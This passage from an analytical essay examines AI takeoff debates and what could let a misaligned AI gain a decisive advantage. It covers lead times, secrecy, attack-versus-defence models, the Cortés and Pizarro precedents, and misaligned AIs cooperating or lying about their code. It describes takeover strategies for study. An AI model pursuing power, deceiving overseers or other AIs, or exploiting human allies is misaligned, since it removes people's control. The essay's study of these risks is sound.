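Yudkowsky doubted that Hanson's own work met this standard. Hanson had modelled an economy in which computers do human work, but in his model the computers became cheaper without thinking faster. Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions someone could add to a standard model before it stopped counting as tested. Hanson answered that economists' simplest models use a single quantity of labour, which covers both the number of workers and their speed. This fairly describes how economists work, but it doesn't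 show that the models are reliable for workers unlike any economists have observed.

Yudkowsky also asked how anyone could have predicted the rise of humans using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. Hanson's rule helps forecasters avoid inventing causes, but it can also make them miss a real cause that has no precedent.

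### Reference class tennis

A reference class is a set of past cases taken as a guide to a new one. Yudkowsky uses the term "reference class tennis" for an argument in which each side keeps answering the other's reference class with its own. Hanson chose the great speed-ups in growth, which suggest an economy that doubles within weeks. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, which suggests steady progress. A LessWrong user, taw, chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by taw's count had always been wrong. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a reference class, it would be the origin of life and the arrival of human design, after which almost nothing continued as before.

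More data about any of these reference classes would not settle the argument, because people disagree about which class AI belongs to. The students' essays don't have this problem. Their earlier essays were about as similar to the next one as they were to each other, so the students could use them to predict when they would finish it. Farming, computer chips and failed prophecies have much less in common. When everyone finds a different reference class obvious, probably none of them is close enough to support a confident forecast.

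Hanson objected to the suggestion that he was using the outside view to end the discussion, since he had spent years engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually do this, though he thought one of Hanson's posts had. Looking for causes doesn't settle disagreements either, because people also find different causes obvious. Yudkowsky's defence is that people can at least check a supposed cause against evidence, whereas he doesn't know what to do once two people have chosen different reference classes.

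### How the cases can all be true

Yudkowsky suggests that the historical cases don't really conflict. They all happened, so they must describe different parts of one function that relates achievements to several inputs.

Suppose a laboratory's output is the quality of its researchers' thinking multiplied by the square root of their number. One historian studies laboratories that quadrupled their staff, finds that output only doubled, and reports diminishing returns. Another compares laboratories of the same size, finds that researchers who think twice as well produce twice as much, and reports constant returns. Both are right, because they measured the effects of different inputs. An AI developer who quadruples the number of researchers and doubles their quality will get four times the output, an increase that neither historian observed.

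This can reconcile much of the evidence about AI. Diminishing returns to hiring more people, or to running the same chess program on faster computers, are compatible with high returns in human evolution, where brains also became better designed.

A function with enough inputs can fit any history, in which case it predicts nothing. Yudkowsky admits that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. He proposes that forecasters write down their curves and state which past observations would rule them out. Tadepalli's two conditions for accelerating AI research partly do this, because they identify quantities researchers can try to estimate.

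### Updating on one observation

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to weigh a single piece of evidence. They start with the odds of one hypothesis against another, then multiply those odds by how many times as likely the evidence is under the first hypothesis as under the second.

Two simple hypotheses are that returns to intelligence are steep, so a mind well above the human level would achieve far more than people do, and that they are flat, so it would achieve only slightly more. The finding that sustaining Moore's law came to require 18 times as many researchers fits flat returns well, so we can assume it would be 90 per cent likely if returns were flat.

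A forecaster also has to ask how likely the finding would be if returns were steep. The engineers' brains did not improve during those decades, so even if better minds would have achieved far more, companies could only hire more people of the usual kind, and the easy improvements would still have run out. Suppose the finding is 90 per cent likely under flat returns and 75 per cent likely under steep ones. It is then 1.2 times as likely under flat returns, and someone who started at even odds should end up at 1.2 to 1, or about 55 per cent confident that returns are flat. The probabilities are guesses, but any two similar numbers would give much the same result.

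An observation is much stronger evidence when the hypotheses give it different probabilities. Suppose AI would have a 60 per cent chance of pulling well ahead of professional forecasters within two years if returns were steep, and a 15 per cent chance if they were flat. Even odds would then become 4 to 1 in favour of steep returns if AI did pull ahead, and about 2 to 1 in favour of flat returns if it didn't.

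Yudkowsky adds that strong evidence should almost never point both ways on the same question. If a debate seems to have strong evidence on both sides, either most of that evidence is weaker than it looks or it bears on different questions.

### Counting a shared cause once

Research on crops and drugs shows the same pattern as research on chips, but that may not justify multiplying the odds by 1.2 again for each field. Doing so for ten fields would turn even odds into about 6 to 1 in favour of flat returns, or 86 per cent confidence.

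That would be right only if the fields were independent. Suppose instead that adding more researchers of the same ability brings diminishing returns everywhere. In the simplest case, every field shows the pattern if this common cause exists, and none does if it doesn't. The record for chips is then enough to establish the cause, and the other nine fields leave the odds at 1.2 to 1. Real fields are less uniform, so each would add something, but far less than another factor of 1.2. Chips and crops are not independent if learning about chips would make you expect the same result for crops even when you already knew whether returns were steep or flat.

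Many of the comparisons also share a broader cause, the human brain. Yudkowsky points out that people with essentially the same brains produced all the technology in recorded history. Modern firms, the record of invention and Hanson's eras of farming and industry therefore cannot show the effect of a change in the brain itself, which is the change that matters most for AI, and neither can more cases of the same kind.

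The evidence for steep returns has a similar problem. Yudkowsky relies on the wide gap in ability between people and chimpanzees, the modest growth in brain size behind it, and the short time in which it appeared. All three come from the history of one lineage, so a forecaster who treats them as independent comes close to counting the rise of a single species three times. They are not quite the same fact, though, since the gap could have required a brain a hundred times larger.

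## What would let a misaligned AI gain a decisive advantage?

A misaligned AI would need a large enough lead over its rivals, including other AIs, and a way to turn its thinking into money, equipment or followers. It would also need opponents too weak or divided to stop it, and goals that made seizing control worth the risk. Steep returns to intelligence would help it gain the lead and probably the resources, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for a decisive advantage.

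Suppose an AI reasons far better than any person, and its developer rents copies of it to ten thousand companies and governments. Together the copies might achieve more than all of humanity, yet nobody would have a decisive advantage, because each copy would work for a different customer. Katja Grace points out that this is the usual outcome for new technologies. This spread of power would last only as long as the copies kept serving their customers.

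Misaligned AI could still be dangerous if returns to intelligence level off at the human level. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. This route requires cheap computing power and AIs that share a goal.

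### What is a two-month lead worth?

Bostrom argued in 2014 that a faster takeoff would widen the gap between the leading project and the rest. In the historical examples he considered, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. How much a lead of that length matters depends on how fast the projects are progressing.

Suppose one developer is two months ahead of five equally good rivals, and the output of everyone's AI grows at the same rate.

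| Output doubles every | Leader's output compared with one rival's | Five rivals' combined output compared with the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.06 times | 4.7 times |
| Year | 1.12 times | 4.5 times |
| Month | 4 times | 1.25 times |
| Two weeks | 20 times | 0.25 times |

Suppose a leader is two months ahead of each of five rivals. If output doubles every year, the leader produces 12 per cent more than each rival, and any two of them together could easily outproduce it. If output doubles every two weeks, the leader produces four times as much as all five combined. If progress then stopped, the rivals would catch up two months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

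Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to express leads in military terms, because output is not the same as the power to impose one's will. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He imagines the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910. If AI sped up progress to 10 to 100 times its pace in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about four months to three years could put a developer 30 years' worth of progress ahead. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage in such a future.

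By Kokotajlo's yardstick, two months would not be enough, because they would equal 20 months of industrial-era progress at the slower speed and about 17 years at the faster one. The yardstick is rough, since nobody can test a war between different decades, and he says he is not a historian.

An AI's lead may matter more against people than against other AIs, because people can't speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical world in which the events of the past century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Governments in such a world might see the danger and still respond too late.

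### Could one developer stay ahead?

Hanson expects growth to spread across a whole economy, because the leader depends on tools made by others, who soon benefit from the leader's advances. On this view, the world economy could double every month without any one AI being able to dictate to the rest. Hanson also doubts that a new design would put one team far ahead. In a passage that Grace quotes, he says that in nine years as an AI researcher he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference". That was well before modern neural networks, so his experience is weak evidence about current AI.

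Christiano adds that a small group with a better technology usually sells it, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. If the group kept the technology to itself, it would have to out-invent everyone else.

Kokotajlo replies that a leader can benefit from its rivals' inventions while hiding its own. Suppose nine developers each make ten advances a month and publish them all, while a tenth makes twelve and keeps them secret. The tenth can use 102 new advances a month, while each of the others can use only 90. The secretive developer therefore pulls further ahead every month, although it makes only about 12 per cent of the advances.

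The nine could respond by sharing their work only with each other, which would leave the tenth with its own 12 advances against their 90. Kokotajlo thinks they would struggle to do this, since AI research depends heavily on rare, talented people talking face to face. But those people can change employers and take secrets with them. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out.

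Kokotajlo's best counterexample is the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union first tested four years after the Americans, despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project. In a fast takeoff, he expects research to speed up much more than spying, so a secret that lasts a year could be worth far more.

### Attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, a draft paper by two philosophers, model a contest between the first powerful AI and the second. The first AI prevails if

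attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the first AI needs 90 days to prepare an attack and the second needs 40 days to prepare a defence. If the second AI is 30 days behind, it is ready on day 70 and both survive. If it is 60 days behind, it is ready on day 100, ten days too late. The time each AI takes to become powerful makes no difference if it is the same for both.

The philosophers suspect that attackers would often have the advantage, at least when neither side has invested much. If an attacker and a defender can each find only one of a program's hundred flaws, there is a 99 per cent chance that they find different ones and the attack works. If both can find all hundred, the defender can fix every one. More capable AI could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

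In one illustration, someone who expects lags of months and attacks that take days concludes with at least 92 per cent confidence that a single AI will prevail. The calculation assumes that an attack capable of permanently disabling every rival exists and that the first AI wants to launch one. It also ignores any attempt by people to detect that AI and shut it down, so the figure is not a forecast of takeover.

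### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think forecasters should worry about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and stop talking about intelligence. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. In their account, people lose control if capable AI systems first gain power and then use it against human interests. Researchers who focus on alignment mostly assume AIs will gain power, so they try to give powerful AIs the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AIs from gaining power.

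"AI as Normal Technology" proposes controlling AI with methods from engineering and computer security. A company can give an AI access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. The paper predicts that companies will do much of this out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. Cruise, a self-driving car company with a poorer safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

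Narayanan and Kapoor's position is the most practical of the main ones, but it has two weaknesses on this question. They are optimistic partly because they expect irreducible error to keep AI from greatly outdoing trained people at forecasting, and expect similar limits on persuasion. If they are wrong about either, controls run by people become less reliable. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, although a decisive advantage would matter most in armed force.

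In *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel observes that physicists don't run the world. Donald Trump is powerful, he argues, because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives its president authority. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, without any single AI outthinking the world.

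A reader replied that intelligence can be a strong input to power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. People can also hand over authority. If companies let AIs make more decisions because it is profitable, the AIs could gain a lot of power without outwitting anyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would not be held back by its starting position. They think it would find ways to act in the outside world and develop technology that people could not counter. The publisher writes that the contest "wouldn't even be close". Their claim is about minds far beyond the human level, so it depends on steep returns to intelligence more than any other position here does. According to Lawfare's review, the book leaves three questions open, including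 whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

*Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an essay in the magazine *Persuasion*, argues that intelligence alone doesn't produce new technology. Designers have to test ideas and revise the ones that fail, and the essay claims that no superintelligence could simulate physical objects well enough to skip this. That goes too far, since engineers already replace many tests with simulations, but some tests will remain slow. Slow tests are a serious obstacle for an AI that has to invent new machines to win, but they matter much less if it can gain control of existing resources through trade, theft or persuasion.

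Christiano suggests that an AI company could also become powerful quickly if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world. Its share of the world's resources could rise from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent because everyone had revalued what it already owned. He considers this unlikely unless the change took most people by surprise.

### The Spanish conquests

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time, then lost many of his men fleeing the city in 1520. He returned in 1521 and captured it. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor at a meeting and later had him killed.

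Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, takes the three men's conquests as evidence that a small force with only a moderate advantage can overcome a vastly larger one. Steel, horses and guns helped, but he doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment would have conquered Mexico. He attributes the rest of the advantage to strategic and diplomatic skill, which the Spanish had gained from earlier conquests. Pizarro, for instance, could copy what had worked for Cortés.

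Disease is the main rival explanation. The Macmillan textbook chapter *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives smallpox as much weight as weapons and strategy in the fall of Tenochtitlán. According to another Macmillan textbook, historians cite several causes, including the conquistadors' boldness and military superiority. The Inca empire was suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived.

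Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had seized their emperor and fled the capital, and that it killed his local allies too. He accepts that disease may have helped the Spanish by spreading chaos. He also cites Afonso de Albuquerque, who had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand soldiers and without help from disease. Afonso is a weaker precedent than Cortés because he held ports instead of conquering empires, had better ships and received more support from home.

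Local allies were at least as important. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so roughly 99 per cent of his army came from Mexico. Many of these warriors resented Aztec rule and saw the Spanish as useful partners. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

Cortés could defeat the Aztecs without being stronger than everyone in Mexico combined, as long as enough of its people thought the Aztecs were the greater threat. Kokotajlo describes a version for AI in which people with AI advisers defeat other people, and the advisers end up in charge. The conquest is the best historical evidence that a decisive advantage doesn't require steep returns to intelligence, since the Spanish had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered. It is weaker evidence about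 how often such attempts succeed, because Kokotajlo chose successful cases. Modern governments also have far more warning about AI than the Aztecs had about Spain.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not use them to take over the world. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it because other countries could outvote it in the United Nations.

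Participants in Grace's discussion of Bostrom's book disagreed about whether the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world. One thought it could have done so by bombing Soviet cities and building more weapons while the country was in disarray. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and had strong air defences. The American stockpile was also small, with about nine bombs in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948. The monopoly may never have been a decisive advantage, even though nuclear weapons were one of the largest jumps in the history of technology.

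American leaders also had little reason to gamble. Suppose a government values its present position at 90, on a scale where destruction is 0 and world control is 100. An attack with an even chance of either result is worth 50 on average, so the government refuses. An AI that wants as many resources as possible, and expects people to leave it 1 per cent of them, values its position at 1. For that AI, the same gamble is worth 50 times as much as doing nothing.

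Bostrom similarly expects a superintelligence to be more willing than a human group to use a decisive advantage. He thinks it might form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. But an AI with modest goals, or one that could get most of what it wanted by trading, would be less willing to use such an advantage, more like the American government. Developers could make an attack less attractive to an AI by giving it something to lose.

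### How states restrain powerful firms

Cortés remained subject to the Spanish crown after his conquests. He was probably the richest man in the New World, but according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*, the crown curtailed his power because of his wealth and popularity. The British East India Company gained more independence and came to rule much of India with its own army. It gained control of Bengal after the Battle of Plassey in 1757, partly by persuading an enemy commander to change sides. The British government took over its Indian territories in 1858, after a major rebellion.

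Governments could treat an AI company the same way. Christiano thinks an economically dominant firm is much more likely to lose its assets to a government than to steal the world's resources without serious consequences. Bostrom also expects powerful states to monitor or take over AI projects if they see an intelligence explosion coming. He warns that they might not notice in time, especially if a project is small and secret from the start.

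These precedents are only partly reassuring. The East India Company ruled Bengal for a century before the state took over, too late to protect the people it had conquered. States can restrain firms because directors and employees live under their laws and can go to prison. An AI has no such personal stake in obeying the law, although a state can still seize the chips, data centres and power supply it depends on. Taking over an AI company would also do little good if the government then gave the same misaligned AI more power.

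### Many AIs instead of one

Several equally capable AIs might keep each other in check. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth will share human values, and people may be able to bargain for a share of the future as small countries do within alliances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think many AIs would be safer than one, unless the AIs fought each other so much that people became casualties.

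Yudkowsky and Soares agree that aligning a tenth of the AIs might be enough to strike a deal. But in *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page on their book's website, they deny that developers can get anywhere near that share with present methods. They say a thousand AIs with different strange goals would be no better for people than one such AI.

The argument for safety in numbers also assumes that each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. If developers use similar training methods, a 10 per cent chance that each AI is aligned might mean a 10 per cent chance that nearly every AI is aligned and a 90 per cent chance that almost none is. Having more AIs would then add little safety.

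Misaligned AIs with different goals might still cooperate. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (Bayesian Investor, 2022) describes Yudkowsky's expectation that they would read each other's code, agree on how much of the future each should control and adopt a shared set of goals. The post argues that this may not go so smoothly, because an AI's values may not fit into an explicit formula and it might lie about which code it is running.

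Misaligned AIs may not need to cooperate perfectly to take control from people. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought a civil war among themselves, yet Spain still came to rule the Aztec and Inca empires. Rival AIs could likewise compete fiercely and still leave people out of whatever agreement they reached. People would then have lost control even though no single AI had a decisive advantage.

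### What each comparison implies for AI takeover

If the strongest reading of the evidence from brains is right, ability rises steadily with the amount of suitable hardware, and a developer would need far more computing power than its rivals to get far ahead. Governments could watch for that because large data centres are hard to hide. But ravens, with far fewer neurons, do as well as great apes on some tests, so a better design could produce a lead that nobody would detect by counting chips. Brain comparisons also show that cleverness alone brings little power. Chimpanzees are much better than rats at solving problems but live only in parts of Africa, while rats live almost everywhere people do.

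Human evolution is the most worrying comparison if Yudkowsky reads it correctly. On his reading, modest changes to an ape's brain were enough to put one species in control of all the others, so a small improvement in design might put one AI far ahead of both people and other AIs. It also weakens the condition about goals, because people drove many species to extinction for land or meat, without wanting to rule them. But unlike people facing an AI, those species could not study their rival, form alliances or switch anything off, and human dominance took many thousands of years to develop.

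If culture explains most of human success, we should worry less about one brilliant AI working alone and more about large numbers of AIs that pool what they learn, even if none is cleverer than a person. The lone AI would be somewhat like Franklin's men in the Arctic, who were intelligent but lacked the local knowledge they needed to survive. Limits on how AIs communicate and copy themselves could then matter as much as limits on how capable each one is. Shared knowledge also tends to spread, so a developer would find it hard to keep its lead unless it kept its AIs' discoveries secret.

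On its strongest reading, the record of firms is more reassuring than that of evolution or brains. Larger groups waste effort on coordination, their members pursue their own interests, and states can break up or take over the ones that become too powerful. If AIs have the same difficulties working together as employees do, a population of them would find it hard to act as one, and people would have time to exploit its divisions. But copies of one AI might avoid some of these difficulties, and their developer can improve every copy at once.

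The history of invention is mainly evidence about how large a lead one developer could gain and how well an AI could turn thinking into resources. If progress comes from thousands of small improvements and has to wait for slow experiments, a developer two months ahead will usually have a product that is better by about two months of ordinary progress. Rivals would catch up before the developer could do much with its lead, and an AI developing new weapons would still have to test them. This history is much less reassuring if AI takes over most of the research, because progress could then speed up for every developer. The advantage from the two-month lead in the example could grow from 12 per cent to twentyfold without any developer making an unusual discovery.
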